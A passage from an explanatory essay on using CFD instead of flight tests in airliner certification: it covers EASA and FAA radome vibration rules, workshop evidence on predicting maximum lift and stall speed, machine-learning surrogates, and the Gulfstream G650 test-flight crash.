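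The flow analysis is the core of most applications that use CFD. EASA generally expects a full Navier–Stokes code with robust turbulence modeling, which in practice usually means RANS. The code must be able to predict whether there is a shock, its strength and position, and how much of the flow has separated. The applicant has to address the code's known weaknesses, including those related to the mesh, the turbulence model, the point where the boundary layer becomes turbulent and the distance to the outer edge of the computed region. The applicant must also consider features missing from the digital airplane, such as small gaps, flap-track fairings or the bending of the structure in flight.

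RANS cannot reproduce the shaking, but the applicant mainly needs to know whether the radome creates a new source of vibration. If the flow behind the radome stays attached and no significant new shock appears, there is little to shake the tail. The danger is that the code predicts attached flow when the real flow would separate.

If the code does predict unsteady or separated flow, the applicant can go on to a vibration analysis, which EASA now calls a dynamic response analysis, to calculate how far the fluctuating air pressures move the structure. The result depends heavily on the frequency of the fluctuations. In a simple textbook model with damping at 2% of the critical value, a force that alternates at the natural frequency moves the structure 25 times as far as the same force held steady. A steady flow solution does not supply those frequencies, so the applicant would need an unsteady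 simulation, measurements or a cautious assumption. Neither regulator gives much guidance on this step. They probably expect most successful applicants to show that the radome does not cause unsteady or separated flow that could shake the tail.

The remaining option is to fly the modified airplane to a lower speed and use the analyses to extrapolate to VDF/MDF. The applicant must then cover the critical conditions from low speed up to the maximum operating speed, VMO/MMO. These may include flight with flaps or landing gear extended, and sideslip, in which the airplane flies slightly sideways.

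The applicant needs to simulate only the critical flight conditions. It documents how it found them and shows that its simplifications would not lead to a wrong conclusion. Choosing the conditions takes judgment, and an applicant who overlooks the worst one can miss a problem even with a good simulation code. If the evidence does not show that the original demonstration still holds, the applicant has to fly the dive. The FAA also notes that a modification may require lowering the airplane's maximum operating and dive speeds while keeping the required margin between them.

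### Testing the code where something goes wrong

The regulator has to accept the validation of the code before the applicant can rely on the flow analysis. To validate the code, the applicant compares its predictions with measurements on a configuration similar to the new one in shape, location and airframe, at speeds up to VDF/MDF. The comparison covers details such as the pressure distribution and the strength and position of shocks. EASA and the FAA both prefer flight test data but may accept a suitable wind-tunnel test. Someone must therefore have already measured a comparable airplane or model at dive conditions, and the applicant saves money by reusing those measurements.

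A similar radome may be so well shaped that it produces no significant shock or separation. In that case, the applicant must also compare the code's results with measurements of another configuration that does produce them. EASA explains that the validation "depends on the flow phenomena of interest being present".

Suppose, for example, that a faulty code always predicts attached flow. On ten well-shaped radomes, where the real flow is attached, it will match the measurements about as well as a good code would, so those matches don't show whether a code can detect separation. A badly shaped fairing where wind tunnel tests have shown separation is a more useful test. If a good code has a 90% chance of matching the measurement and the faulty one has a 5% chance of seeming to match because of some other error, a match favors the good code by 18 to 1.

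I think this is the best idea in either document, though it leaves some difficulties.

The configuration with separation may differ from the new radome in other ways, and a code that predicts one separated flow well may predict another badly. Bekemeyer and colleagues list this as a source of uncertainty, giving the example of measuring a code's error on a simplified bump and then assuming the same error for a bump on an aircraft. Neither regulator states how closely the predicted shock or separated area must match the measured one, so deciding what is close enough is again a matter of judgment.

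Two other requirements make that judgment harder to abuse. The regulator must agree to the test cases in advance, so an applicant can't try many comparisons and submit only those that came out well. The applicant must also show that whoever runs the code is qualified to do so and to interpret the results. This partly answers Oberkampf's complaint that complex simulations resemble expert opinion, because regulators assess the expert's qualifications as well as the code.

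### A radome at 370 knots

The 2025 challenge problem provides a public radome design that is 2,972 mm long, 1,200 mm wide and 327 mm high, and sits on top of the fuselage behind the wing. Bekemeyer and colleagues set the problem to study steady loads on the radome, but the radome's dimensions and the flight conditions also illustrate the vibration rule.

One of the dive cases is at 370 knots equivalent airspeed. Equivalent airspeed is the speed that would give the same dynamic pressure in air of standard sea-level density, 1.225 kg/m³. Since 370 knots is 190.3 m/s, the dynamic pressure is

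q = ½ρ₀V² = ½ × 1.225 × 190.3² ≈ 22,200 N/m²

In cruise, the equivalent airspeed is 273.1 knots, and the same formula gives a dynamic pressure of about 12,100 N/m². For the same flow pattern, air forces grow in proportion to dynamic pressure. A pressure fluctuation of 1% of dynamic pressure would be 121 N/m² in cruise and 222 N/m² in the dive.

The flow pattern also changes, mainly with the Mach number. The last column below shows how much the air must speed up, relative to the airplane's speed, to reach the local speed of sound. It comes from the standard relation √((5 + M²)/6)/M − 1, where M is the airplane's Mach number.

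| Condition | Altitude | Mach number | Equivalent airspeed (knots) | Dynamic pressure (N/m²) | Speed-up needed to reach the speed of sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 35,000 ft | 0.85 | 273.1 | 12,092 | 15% |
| Maximum operating Mach number | 35,000 ft | 0.89 | 286 | 13,257 | 10% |
| Dive at sea level | 0 ft | 0.56 | 370 | 22,191 | 68% |
| Dive at high altitude | 30,000 ft | 0.96 | 346 | 19,411 | 3% |

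As a rough estimate, half of a smooth ellipsoid with the radome's dimensions, resting on a flat surface, would speed up slow-moving air by about 10%. The increase is somewhat larger near the speed of sound, and a real radome with blunter ends would speed up the air more. A shock is therefore very unlikely in the sea-level dive, despite the high dynamic pressure, and very likely in the high-altitude dive. At the maximum operating Mach number, the flow over the radome is close to the point where a shock forms.

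This makes it hard to extrapolate from slower flights. A crew could fly the airplane smoothly at Mach 0.89, with a weak shock on the radome or none, and learn little about a strong shock at Mach 0.96. The analysis has to cover the speeds above those flown, which is why both regulators want the code validated up to dive speed.

To use CFD for the vibration rule, an engineer would simulate the airplane with and without the radome at the critical conditions. The original airplane already has shocks at Mach 0.96, so the engineer would look for what the radome adds: a new or stronger shock, a larger separated area, or a disturbed wake that reaches the tail. Sideslip matters because it moves the wake sideways, and the wake may then reach a part of the tail that it misses in straight flight. At 5 degrees, the largest angle in the challenge problem, the wake shifts by very roughly 0.9 meters for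 every 10 meters it travels.

The engineer would then need measurements to support the result. Published wind-tunnel data exist for this airliner design without a radome, and Bekemeyer and colleagues also point to experiments on smooth bumps built to study separation. Probably neither set would satisfy EASA alone, because neither measures the flow around a radome mounted on an airliner. A manufacturer with private data from an earlier radome would be in a much better position.

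### The flights that remain

EASA and the FAA differ over how much flying an applicant can avoid. Paragraph (d) of § 25.251 forbids any perceptible buffeting in straight cruising flight up to VMO/MMO, except buffeting that warns of a stall. The first version of EASA's *Equivalent Safety Finding on CS 25.251(b)* let an applicant skip the dive but still required a flight to VMO/MMO to satisfy paragraph (d). Under Issue 2, EASA requires neither test once it has accepted both the simulation's validation and its results.

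The FAA's draft is more cautious than EASA's finding. Once the FAA has accepted the same evidence, the dive "may not be required", but a crew should still fly to VMO/MMO and check for buffeting. The draft covers external modifications in general, whereas EASA's finding covers large radomes and antenna fairings on the fuselage, and other fairings only if EASA agrees case by case.

The FAA had posted the undated draft on its website by June 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version since. At the end of 2025, the active edition was the *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes Including Change 1* (2018). Change 1 deals with wind and with stalls close to the ground. Change 2 would give every applicant published guidance on a method that the FAA has so far accepted case by case.

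The value of skipping the dive depends on who is applying. EASA's *Proposed Equivalent Safety Finding to CS 25.251(b)* includes the agency's response to Embraer, a manufacturer, which objected that the first version could make compliance harder. Embraer wrote that for an original manufacturer, a flight to VDF/MDF differs little in cost, time or risk from one to VMO/MMO, so the manufacturer would be doing complex analysis to avoid a fairly easy test. EASA replied that it wanted to spare applicants experimental flights outside the normal operating range, and that anyone who preferred the dive could fly it. The change will therefore probably benefit mainly independent companies that modify airplanes and have no crew or equipment for dive tests. These companies may also lack the manufacturer's data, which makes validation harder.

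Issue 2 partly answers Embraer's objection, since an applicant can now avoid both flights. The FAA's approach still seems wiser. A flight within normal operating limits is much cheaper and safer than a dive, and the aircraft has every antenna and gap that the engineers left out of the simulation. The vibration on the A330s and A340s occurred at speeds that airlines fly every day, so a test flight would have had some chance of revealing it. But the noise was in the rear cabin, and the pilots might not have noticed it.

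### Why the credit is narrow

The credit covers only part of what can go wrong with a radome. In 2021 the FAA learned that several fittings attaching a radome to the fuselage had cracked to the point of failure on modified Boeing 737s. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2021) ordered operators to remove the equipment before further flight, because a detached radome could hit the tail. No airplane on the US register was affected at the time. The FAA did not give the cause of the cracks, but an analysis showing smooth airflow would not by itself establish that the fittings could survive years of use. Separate rules cover fatigue, lightning, sudden decompression and bird strikes. For bird strikes, EASA requires either tests or analysis backed by sufficient tests, and warns that composite failure in such an impact is hard to predict.

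EASA has also resisted extending the credit to other parts of the airplane. Boeing asked it to include any external modification with the potential for excessive vibration. EASA refused, partly because it would then have to define that potential. It said it meant the credit for limited changes away from the surfaces that provide lift or control. A fairing on the wing could alter the lift, the stall or the conditions at which buffet begins, so an applicant would have much more to prove.

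Neither regulator offers this route for a new type. EASA's finding applies only to modified airplanes, and it still requires a flight demonstration up to VDF/MDF for a new type. Under the FAA's draft, the crew of a new type starts from steady flight at VMO/MMO and accelerates to VDF/MDF at several altitudes, from the highest practicable cruise altitude to the lowest. The airplane should be as heavy as practicable, with its center of gravity near the forward limit, and the crew should also test it at dive speed with the speed brakes out.

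The difference is that a radome goes onto an airplane that has already passed this test. The engineer can run the same code with and without the radome, and many of the code's errors, such as a slightly misplaced shock on the wing, will appear in both results and largely cancel when the two are compared. The main error that does not cancel is a mistake about the flow around the radome itself, which the validation rule addresses directly. A new airplane has no earlier dive to compare against, so none of the simulation's errors cancel in this way.

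## Predicting maximum lift and stall speed

The rules require the actual value of a new wing's maximum lift coefficient, CLmax, so the kind of comparison that helps with a radome isn't enough. CLmax determines the stall speed, and the lowest permitted takeoff and landing speeds are multiples of the stall speed. An error of a few percent in CLmax therefore affects the speed of every approach the airplane flies.

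### From lift to landing speed

For an airplane of weight W and wing area S, in air of density ρ, setting the maximum lift equal to the weight gives the stall speed:

V = √(2W / (ρ S CLmax))

This is called the 1-g stall speed. Under the FAA's *§ 25.103 Stall speed* (2012), the applicant chooses a reference stall speed, VSR, which may not be lower than the 1-g stall speed. To measure the 1-g speed, a pilot idles the engines and lets the airplane slow by no more than one knot per second until the lift coefficient peaks. The wing may then be carrying slightly less than the airplane's full weight, so the rule requires dividing the measured speed by the square root of the load factor. For example, a peak at 110 knots and 0.95 g gives a stall speed of 112.9 knots.

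The definition dates from the FAA's *1-g Stall Speed as the Basis for Compliance With Part 25* (2002). Before then, the stall speed was the lowest speed the pilot reached in the maneuver. On modern swept wings, that could be well below the lowest speed at which the wing could support the airplane's weight, and it varied with the pilot's technique. The 1-g speed is typically about 6% higher, so the FAA proposed cutting the multiples of stall speed used to set operating speeds by about 6%, which would keep the actual operating speeds the same. The FAA also noted that 1-g speeds are easier to predict. This helps with calculating stall speed because engineers can try to compute CLmax with CFD, but they can't use it to predict how hard a pilot will pull.

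The eCFR's *§ 25.125 Landing* requires an approach speed of at least 1.23 times VSR. § 25.107, as printed by the FAA (2013), sets a minimum takeoff safety speed of 1.13 times VSR for most jets. The old multiples were 1.3 for landing and 1.2 for takeoff. Other limits, such as the speed needed to control the airplane after an engine failure, can raise either speed.

Take an airplane that weighs 700 kN, with 125 m² of wing and a true CLmax of 2.7 with its flaps set for landing. At sea level the formula gives these speeds:

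| CLmax used in the calculation | Stall speed (knots) | Lowest approach speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.70 (correct) | 113.1 | 139.1 |
| 2.835 (5% too high) | 110.4 | 135.8 |
| 2.565 (5% too low) | 116.0 | 142.7 |

If the engineer overestimates CLmax by 5%, the calculated stall speed is 2.7 knots too low and the approach speed 3.3 knots too low. The crew would approach at 1.20 times the true stall speed instead of 1.23. That loss is modest, but the effect on stall warning is worse. In the same rulemaking, the FAA proposed that the warning begin at least 3 knots or 3% above VSR, whichever is greater. If engineers set the warning 3% above the calculated stall speed, it would begin at 113.7 knots, about half a knot above the true stall speed. The FAA had rejected a margin of one or two knots as unacceptably small.

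Underestimating CLmax is safe, but it lowers the weight at which the airplane may land. At a given approach speed, that weight is proportional to CLmax, so a 5% underestimate lowers it by 35 kN, or about 3.6 tonnes of payload or fuel. A manufacturer can't make up for a doubtful calculation with a generous safety factor, because its competitors will measure their stall speeds in flight and sell airplanes that can land with more payload or fuel.

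### Why the simulation struggles near the maximum

For takeoff and landing, an airliner extends slats from the front edge of the wing and flaps from the rear, leaving narrow gaps that air flows through. The slats and flaps greatly raise the maximum lift, but they also make the flow much more complicated than in cruise. Most of the public evidence on how well CFD handles this flow comes from the High Lift Prediction Workshops, a series open to anyone that AIAA began in 2010. The organizers publish a shape that has been tested in a wind tunnel, participants compute the flow around it with their own codes, and everyone compares the results. Christopher Rumsey of NASA's Langley Research Center, who has co-written the summaries of the series since it began, reviewed the first four workshops in *High-Lift Prediction Workshops*.

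Small metal brackets hold the slats to the wing, and near the stall they affect the flow more than their size would suggest. In 2013, participants compared their results with photographs of oil on the surface of a wind-tunnel model, which shows the direction of the flow. The photographs showed wedge-shaped patches of separated flow behind the brackets, near the rear of the main wing. Most simulations without the brackets predicted that lift would keep rising well past the real stall. Even the bundles of pressure tubes that ran alongside the brackets on the model seemed to have some influence.

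Airflow over the flaps is hard to predict at lower angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The flaps carry their heaviest load at these angles, and the air may separate from their smoothly curved surfaces. No sharp edge fixes where the air separates, so the location depends on the details of the boundary layer. As the angle increases, the flaps carry less load, and the critical region moves toward the slats and the main wing. A code therefore has to predict different kinds of separation at lower and higher angles.

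The boundary layer starts out laminar, flowing in smooth sheets, and becomes turbulent further back, but most workshop simulations treat it as turbulent from the start. This simplification matters most on the slats, where the thickness of the layer near CLmax affects how much lift the whole wing can reach. Laminar flow covers a larger fraction of a small wind-tunnel model than of a full-size airplane, so a code may need to predict the transition accurately to match tunnel measurements, even if the transition matters less in flight.

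Near the stall, a RANS code's answer can also depend on the assumed flow from which the code starts. Participants in 2010 found that when they started from a uniform stream, the code sometimes settled on a solution with far too much separation. When they started from a finished solution at a slightly lower angle, they could sometimes reach a different solution with more lift, and both solutions can look finished. *Sensitivities of Free-Air RANS and DDES Methods on the High-Lift NASA CRM* (2024) found the same sensitivity, and starting from a lower angle only delayed the false separation to higher angles.

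An engineer who has a measurement can pick the solution closer to it, but a manufacturer that wants to skip the measurement can't choose this way. There is some evidence from the 2022 workshop that engineers can avoid the low-lift solution by using finer meshes and running the code until its remaining errors are as small as the computer can represent. If so, part of this problem is numerical and could be fixed.

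### The workshops from 2010 to 2022

The wind-tunnel models became more realistic, and the number of participating groups doubled. For comparison with the Reynolds numbers below, the highest in the 2024 workshop was about 30 million, which is flight scale.

| Year | Shape compared with measurements | Reynolds number (millions) | Groups | Sets of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NASA trapezoidal wing, a simplified half-airplane | 4.3 | 21 | 39 |
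| 2013 | DLR-F11, an airliner model in landing configuration | 1.35 and 15.1 | 26 | 48 |
| 2017 | Japanese JSM airliner model, with and without engine | 1.93 | 35 | 79 |
| 2022 | High-lift Common Research Model (CRM-HL), half-airplane at one-tenth scale | 5.49 | 44 | 184 |

The CRM-HL is the version of NASA's public airliner design with slats and flaps. It first appeared in 2017, in a study that compared simulation codes with each other but not with measurements.

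In all four workshops, the results were fairly close together at low angles of attack and spread out near maximum lift. Some of the spread came from coding errors. In 2017 the organizers set a simple verification test for the most popular turbulence model, and only 6 of 19 codes reproduced the reference answer. By 2022, all but two submissions passed a similar test. But codes that had passed still disagreed on the full airplane, so coding errors were not the main cause.

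Before the 2022 workshop, each group computed alone and first saw the other groups' results at the meeting. For the 2022 workshop, groups that used similar methods met online for a year beforehand and shared ideas and early results. They could catch errors sooner, and they learned faster. But their final answers were no longer independent, which matters when the spread between teams is used to estimate uncertainty.

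### The right lift from the wrong flow

A few RANS results came close to the measured lift near the maximum, but with errors that roughly cancelled. In 2017 the organizers found that the simulations collectively showed a large separated area on the outer part of the JSM wing, behind one or more slat brackets, where pressure measurements showed attached flow. Near the wing root, the simulations had too little separation. They therefore predicted too little lift on the outer wing and too much near the root.

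Rumsey reports the same pattern in 2022. Five groups that year simulated the wind tunnel as well as the aircraft model, and all five matched the raw lift measurements very closely. One of them used RANS and probably still predicted separation in the wrong places. A regulator who saw only the lift curves would have had no reason to prefer the other four simulations.

Such a match gives little support for a prediction on another airplane. Suppose flow separation near the root lowers the real wing's lift coefficient by 0.10, but the code predicts the same loss on the outer wing instead. The totals agree, but only for this shape. If the designers then improve the slat brackets on the outer wing, the code will predict a large gain in lift that the real wing won't show, because the real flow there was already attached. On a swept wing, the position of the separation also affects whether the nose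 pitches up or down at the stall, so a code can match the total lift and still get the pitch direction wrong.

A simulation can also predict stall too early by showing plausible but false flow separation. *Sensitivities of Free-Air RANS and DDES Methods on the High-Lift NASA CRM* found false patches of outer-wing separation at an angle of attack of 17 degrees with every turbulence model it tried, and none of the usual corrections to the most popular model helped much. It concluded that engineers cannot trust current RANS methods to predict CLmax for such a complex airplane, though they can still use them at lower angles. It suggested running two turbulence models as a simple check, since their answers begin to differ where the false separation appears. A large difference is a useful warning, but a small one is only weak reassurance because the models share many weaknesses.

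### The 2024 workshop

For the fifth workshop, in August 2024, the organizers added parts to the CRM-HL in steps to find out which one makes prediction difficult. Participants simulated the plain wing and body, then added the slats, then the flaps, then the engine housings. The measurements with slats came from a model at about one-twentieth scale in a wind tunnel run by ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. *WMLES Technology Focus Group Summary* (Kiris, 2024) lists 12 teams that used WMLES and more than 40 observers.

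The High Lift Prediction Workshop's *Committee Summary* (2024) gives the scatter of the lift coefficient for each method. It defines scatter as 2√3 times the standard deviation, which is the full range of the results if they are evenly spread. A scatter of 0.2 thus means that results lie roughly within 0.1 of their average.

| Configuration | Angle of attack | RANS | Hybrid RANS–LES | WMLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
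| Slats only | Low | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Slats only | Near maximum lift | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Slats and flaps | Low | 0.077 | 0.087 | 0.148 |
| Slats and flaps | Near maximum lift | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Full landing configuration | Low | 0.097 | 0.255 | 0.167 |
| Full landing configuration | Near maximum lift | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

For the earlier example airplane, with a CLmax of 2.7, a scatter of 0.47 corresponds to a range of about 10 knots in stall speed, and 0.19 to about 4 knots. The newer methods are clearly better near maximum lift, but RANS gives the most consistent results at low angles of attack with the flaps out.

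Scatter measures only how far the teams disagree with one another, so low scatter doesn't mean their results are accurate. The hybrid methods had their smallest scatter near maximum lift, 0.06, on the configuration with slats and flaps, but that was also where their median result matched the measurements worst. WMLES did much better with slats only, where its median was extremely accurate despite the larger scatter.

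With every method, adding the flaps moved the results further from each other and from the measurements than adding any other part did. Adding the engine housings generally improved the match again, so difficulty did not simply grow with complexity. The plain wing and body was one of the harder cases, because without a slat the result is very sensitive to the airflow at the wing's front edge.

The organizers also compared the flow patterns beyond the stall. Every RANS solution had false separation behind the slat brackets, and every WMLES or hybrid solution looked more realistic. This is the best evidence that the newer methods' predictions are closer because they reproduce the flow more accurately.

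Even so, WMLES has compensating errors of its own. About half of the teams considerably overestimated how well the flow stays attached to the flaps, which gives too much lift at low angles. Many also predicted too little maximum lift. Some of them then added a sensor that let the boundary layer on the slats stay laminar, which moved their results sharply toward the measurements, but the organizers doubted that the method was truly predictive. When the organizers plotted the error in lift against the angle of attack, all of the best WMLES results had a similar slope, and choices of mesh and model shifted the error up or down. A team could therefore bring its error at maximum lift close to zero and still be wrong at other angles.

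WMLES is also weak on verification. In a separate exercise on the plain wing and body at 11 degrees, carefully run RANS codes with the same turbulence model gave lift coefficients between 1.076 and 1.080. The WMLES results spread over about 0.1 and seemed to converge toward two different answers, near 1.02 and 1.08. The organizers would expect two wind tunnels to agree within 0.01. There were no measurements for this case, so nobody could tell which WMLES answer was more accurate. Engineers can now reliably compute what a RANS model predicts, even if the prediction is wrong. WMLES often gives a better prediction near the stall, but two teams can't yet count on getting the same one.

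The last exercise raised the Reynolds number in steps from about 1 million to 30 million. The absolute values were too inconsistent for the organizers to draw useful conclusions from them. The trend within each team's results was more consistent and looked fairly similar to preliminary measurements, though the organizers warned that better measurements might still overturn this apparent agreement. As with the radome, many errors seem to cancel when an engineer compares two runs of the same code. A manufacturer might therefore measure CLmax in a wind tunnel and use CFD only to predict how it changes at full size, which would be easier to defend than predicting CLmax with CFD alone. The organizers would like the computed change in CLmax to be accurate to between 0.005 and 0.01.

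Based on statistics from three workshops, the organizers concluded that scatter near maximum lift is not necessarily smaller for simpler shapes and is "not going away over time". Those statistics combine results from many codes and methods, including results from newcomers. One expert team could do much better than the group as a whole, but a regulator would have to know in advance which team that was.

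These figures come from a preliminary analysis. Adam Clark of Boeing, Rumsey and two colleagues published the final summary of the workshop in 2025. In 2026, Clark and other researchers still cited the summary for the view that high-lift flows are difficult for RANS and keep the industry dependent on wind tunnels.

### NASA's target and the 2025 review

NASA had set itself the formal challenge of developing efficient tools that compute the larger eddies and predict an airliner's CLmax as accurately as a certification flight test measures it. That standard of accuracy is close to the one § 25.21 sets for calculations. In practice, researchers aimed to predict CLmax to within 5%, mainly with WMLES.

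The 5% target probably does not satisfy the rule. In the earlier example, 5% amounted to 2.7 knots, about four-fifths of the proposed stall-warning margin. A fair comparison would also require knowing how much CLmax varies when different crews measure it on the same airplane, and the published account of the challenge does not give that figure. The target is still useful for research because a prediction can fail to meet it.

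NASA used its May 2025 workshop to judge the progress. An independent panel wrote an evaluation that NASA has not made public. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the closing discussion, in which three groups of participants answered the same questions. They agreed that WMLES had become substantially better at predicting CLmax for realistic airliner shapes, and said that industry was beginning to trust it for specific questions about real flight problems.

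Their list of gaps is longer, and the most serious is that nobody had yet used WMLES to predict the behavior of a representative airplane that the field had not already used for validation. Almost all of the progress came from one design, the CRM-HL, whose measured behavior everyone in the field knows. Researchers choose meshes and settings partly by what worked last time, so a good result on the CRM-HL may reflect years of practice with that shape. The workshop participants acknowledged that their collaborative results were not very independent or truly "blind".

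The CRM-HL may also be an easy test. Some participants observed that pressure dominates its flow, which makes it far easier to predict than flows where friction matters more. The flow over a smooth bump designed by Boeing is harder to predict, even though the bump has no slats or flaps.

WMLES also often did worse than RANS at low angles of attack. This is a problem for certification because airplanes spend almost no time at CLmax. At 1.23 times the stall speed, the example airplane flies at a lift coefficient of about 1.8, well below CLmax. A manufacturer could use RANS there and WMLES near the stall, but it would have to justify where it switched, and both methods have trouble with the flaps.

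Other problems include the amount of computing required, the need for an expert to design the mesh, and the difficulty of accounting for surface roughness, wing bending under load, and uncertainty in the results. However, one participant suggested that transition from laminar to turbulent flow may matter less at full size, so some of the errors seen in wind-tunnel comparisons could shrink in flight. This is plausible, but proving it would take flight-scale measurements.

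Coleman and colleagues report that eddy-resolving methods are not yet viable as general tools to predict flap separation, much less as a basis for certification by analysis. In one of the three groups, about two-thirds wanted NASA to keep the current challenge or something very similar. The others feared that sponsors would see more years spent on the same problem as a sign of failure.

### Machine learning and the results of 2026

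Cheaper computing has since made much larger studies possible. *HiLiftAeroML* (Ashton, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,800 WMLES simulations, covering 180 variants of the CRM-HL with different slat and flap positions, each at ten angles of attack from 4 to 22 degrees. Each simulation used 300 to 500 million cells. The team, from NVIDIA, Boeing and the software company Cadence, released the simulations as training data for machine-learning models.

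One of the variants was a landing configuration that ONERA had measured, which the team used as a blind test of its largely automated procedure. The computed lift, drag and pitching moment agreed reasonably well with the measurements. Near the stall, the simulation also reproduced the wedge-shaped separation on the outer wing and another near the kink in the wing's rear edge. That is a better result than matching total lift alone, and it suggests that WMLES no longer needs an expert to adjust the mesh by hand for each case.

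This work does not fill the main gap identified in the 2025 review. The measurements cover only three angles of attack at the chosen conditions. The wind-tunnel results had been published in 2024, so the test was blind only in the sense that the team did not tune the procedure to that case. The team again used the CRM-HL shape, at a Reynolds number of 1.6 million, far below flight scale. The simulations had no special treatment of transition, and the team chose the Reynolds number partly to limit the effect of transition on the slats. Ashton and colleagues caution that the checks do not establish the same accuracy for all 180 variants.

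The dataset also shows how machine-learning models behave near the stall. These models learn from finished simulations and then estimate the flow for a new case with far less computation than a new simulation would take. Ashton and colleagues trained two models, GeoTransolver and Transolver, and withheld different groups of simulations for testing. The table gives R² for lift, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. The figures for GeoTransolver come first.

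| Simulations withheld for testing | R² for lift | Error in surface pressure |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 0.992 and 0.993 | 5% and 5% |
| Larger slat and flap deflections than in training | 0.992 and 0.987 | 5% and 6% |
| Higher angles of attack than in training | −2.9 and −18.3 | 49% and 66% |
| Stalled cases | −0.10 and −0.06 | 40% and 39% |

The models work for new slat and flap positions, but they fail when the flow separates if they were trained only on attached flow. An engineer who looked only at the first two rows would think the models were ready for use. Even where they work, they reproduce any errors in the WMLES results, and Ashton and colleagues list reliable estimates of the models' uncertainty as an unsolved problem.

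Other researchers use machine learning to correct turbulence models. *Data-driven Augmentation of a Turbulence Model in Three dimensional Separated Flows* (2025) tested a corrected RANS model on the JSM, the Japanese airliner model from the 2017 workshop. The uncorrected turbulence model predicted stall at 14.5 degrees, about 5.5 degrees too low, while the corrected one matched the measured stall angle of 20.1 degrees. *Field Inversion Symbolic Regression with Embedded Equation Learner* (2026) predicted the stall angle and maximum lift of a two-part airfoil, a much simpler shape with no brackets, fuselage or wing tip.

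These are impressive improvements for little extra computation. Rumsey doubted in 2024 that such corrections would soon work in general, because they tend to succeed only on flows much like those they were trained on. The JSM result is some evidence against that, though the shape and its measurements had been public for years. A similar attempt within WMLES went less well. *General-purpose Data-driven Wall Model for Low-speed Flows Part I* (2025) tested a learned model of the layer next to the surface on the 2024 configuration with slats and flaps. Near and beyond the stall, the results from both this model and the conventional wall model deviated significantly from the reference data.

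The public evidence still supports the 2025 verdict that WMLES is the most promising way to compute CLmax, but that no one has shown it can replace the stall tests of a new airplane. A convincing demonstration would be a prediction for an unfamiliar design, with a stated uncertainty, submitted before anyone takes the measurements.

Winski and Rivers (2025), in *High Lift Common Research Model Ecosystem Meeting*, listed further NASA wind-tunnel tests through April 2027, including one planned for October 2026 to measure the flow on and around the wing. Such measurements would make it much harder for a code to pass if it predicts the right lift but the wrong flow. Up to 2024, only the 2013 workshop had published velocity measurements to compare simulations with, and the simulations generally matched them poorly.

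AIAA has scheduled the sixth workshop for June 5 and 6, 2027, in San Diego. Rumsey expected the series to stay focused on the CRM-HL for the foreseeable future. If it does, the workshop will test the codes more thoroughly on a familiar airplane but will not provide the missing prediction for a new one.

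## Stall behavior in real airplanes: the Gulfstream G650 and Hawker accidents

A pilot can know an airplane's correct stall speed and still not know what the airplane will do when it stalls. The nose may drop gently while the wings stay level, or it may rise and deepen the stall. One wing may also stall before the other and roll the airplane. This behavior, which engineers call the airplane's stall characteristics, is harder to compute than maximum lift.

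If the outer right wing of the 700 kN airplane from the earlier stall-speed example stalls first, and the right half of the wing loses 5% of its lift, total lift falls by only 2.5%, well within NASA's 5% target for CLmax. But the imbalance rolls the airplane to the right, as a 1.8-tonne weight hung far out on that wing would. A code could therefore predict the stall speed well but miss the roll. The high-lift workshops offer little evidence on this point, because the wind-tunnel models from 2010 and 2022 were half-airplanes, which can't show one wing stalling before the other.

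### What pilots have to show

Under § 25.201, pilots stall the airplane in straight flight and in 30-degree banked turns, with the engines idling and with some power, in every likely combination of flaps and landing gear. The airplane counts as stalled when the nose drops and the pilot can't readily stop it, when shaking strongly deters the pilot from slowing further, or when the control column is fully back and the nose no longer rises.

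Under § 25.203, the ailerons and rudder must work in the normal direction up to the stall, the nose must not pitch up abnormally, and the pilot must be able to recover with normal use of the controls. In a stall with the wings level, the airplane may not roll more than about 20 degrees before it recovers.

Section 25.207 requires a clear warning, early enough to prevent an accidental stall. The warning can come from the airplane's natural shaking or from a device, but a light alone is not enough. Most airliners and business jets have a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column. In a slow deceleration, the warning must begin at least 5 knots or 5%, whichever is greater, above the speed at which the pilot identifies the stall.

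To compute stall behavior, an applicant would have to simulate the separated flow on both wings, the airplane's motion and the pilot's response together. Slotnick's timetable puts such a simulation in 2036 or later, so manufacturers test stalls in flight.

### The G650 takeoff

On April 2, 2011, a prototype of the Gulfstream G650, a business jet, stalled as it lifted off from Roswell, New Mexico. The crash killed the two test pilots and two flight test engineers aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012).

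The crew was testing a takeoff with one engine at idle to imitate an engine failure. The airplane was supposed to reach 35 feet at its takeoff safety speed, V2, which was 135 knots for that run. A low V2 keeps the takeoff short, and Gulfstream had guaranteed that the G650 could take off in 6,000 feet. But all 11 earlier takeoffs that morning had been 4 to 12 knots too fast, so the pilots had begun raising the nose sooner and further to hold the speed down.

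On the twelfth takeoff, the outer part of the right wing stalled about a fifth of a second after the last wheels left the runway. The airplane rolled right, and two seconds later its wingtip hit the ground. The airplane slid off the runway into a concrete structure. The impact was survivable, but the airplane caught fire.

Near the ground, the airflow over a wing changes, so the wing produces more lift at a given angle of attack but stalls at a lower angle. This ground effect fades with height and is negligible above about one wingspan, roughly 100 feet for the G650. Gulfstream had allowed for ground effect, but not enough. The table gives the angles for the flap setting used in the accident. The CFD figure is the stall angle away from the ground minus 3.25 degrees, the largest reduction that Gulfstream later computed.

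| | Angle of attack (degrees) |
|---|---|
| Predicted stall away from the ground | 14.7 |
| Predicted stall near the ground | 13.1 |
| Setting of the stick shaker | 12.3 |
| Stall near the ground, from CFD after the accident | About 11.5 |
| Actual stall | 11.2 |

Because the stick shaker was set incorrectly, it started 1.7 seconds after the stall, too late to warn the pilot. He responded correctly by pushing the nose down, and the shaking stopped while the wing was still stalled, falsely indicating that he had recovered.

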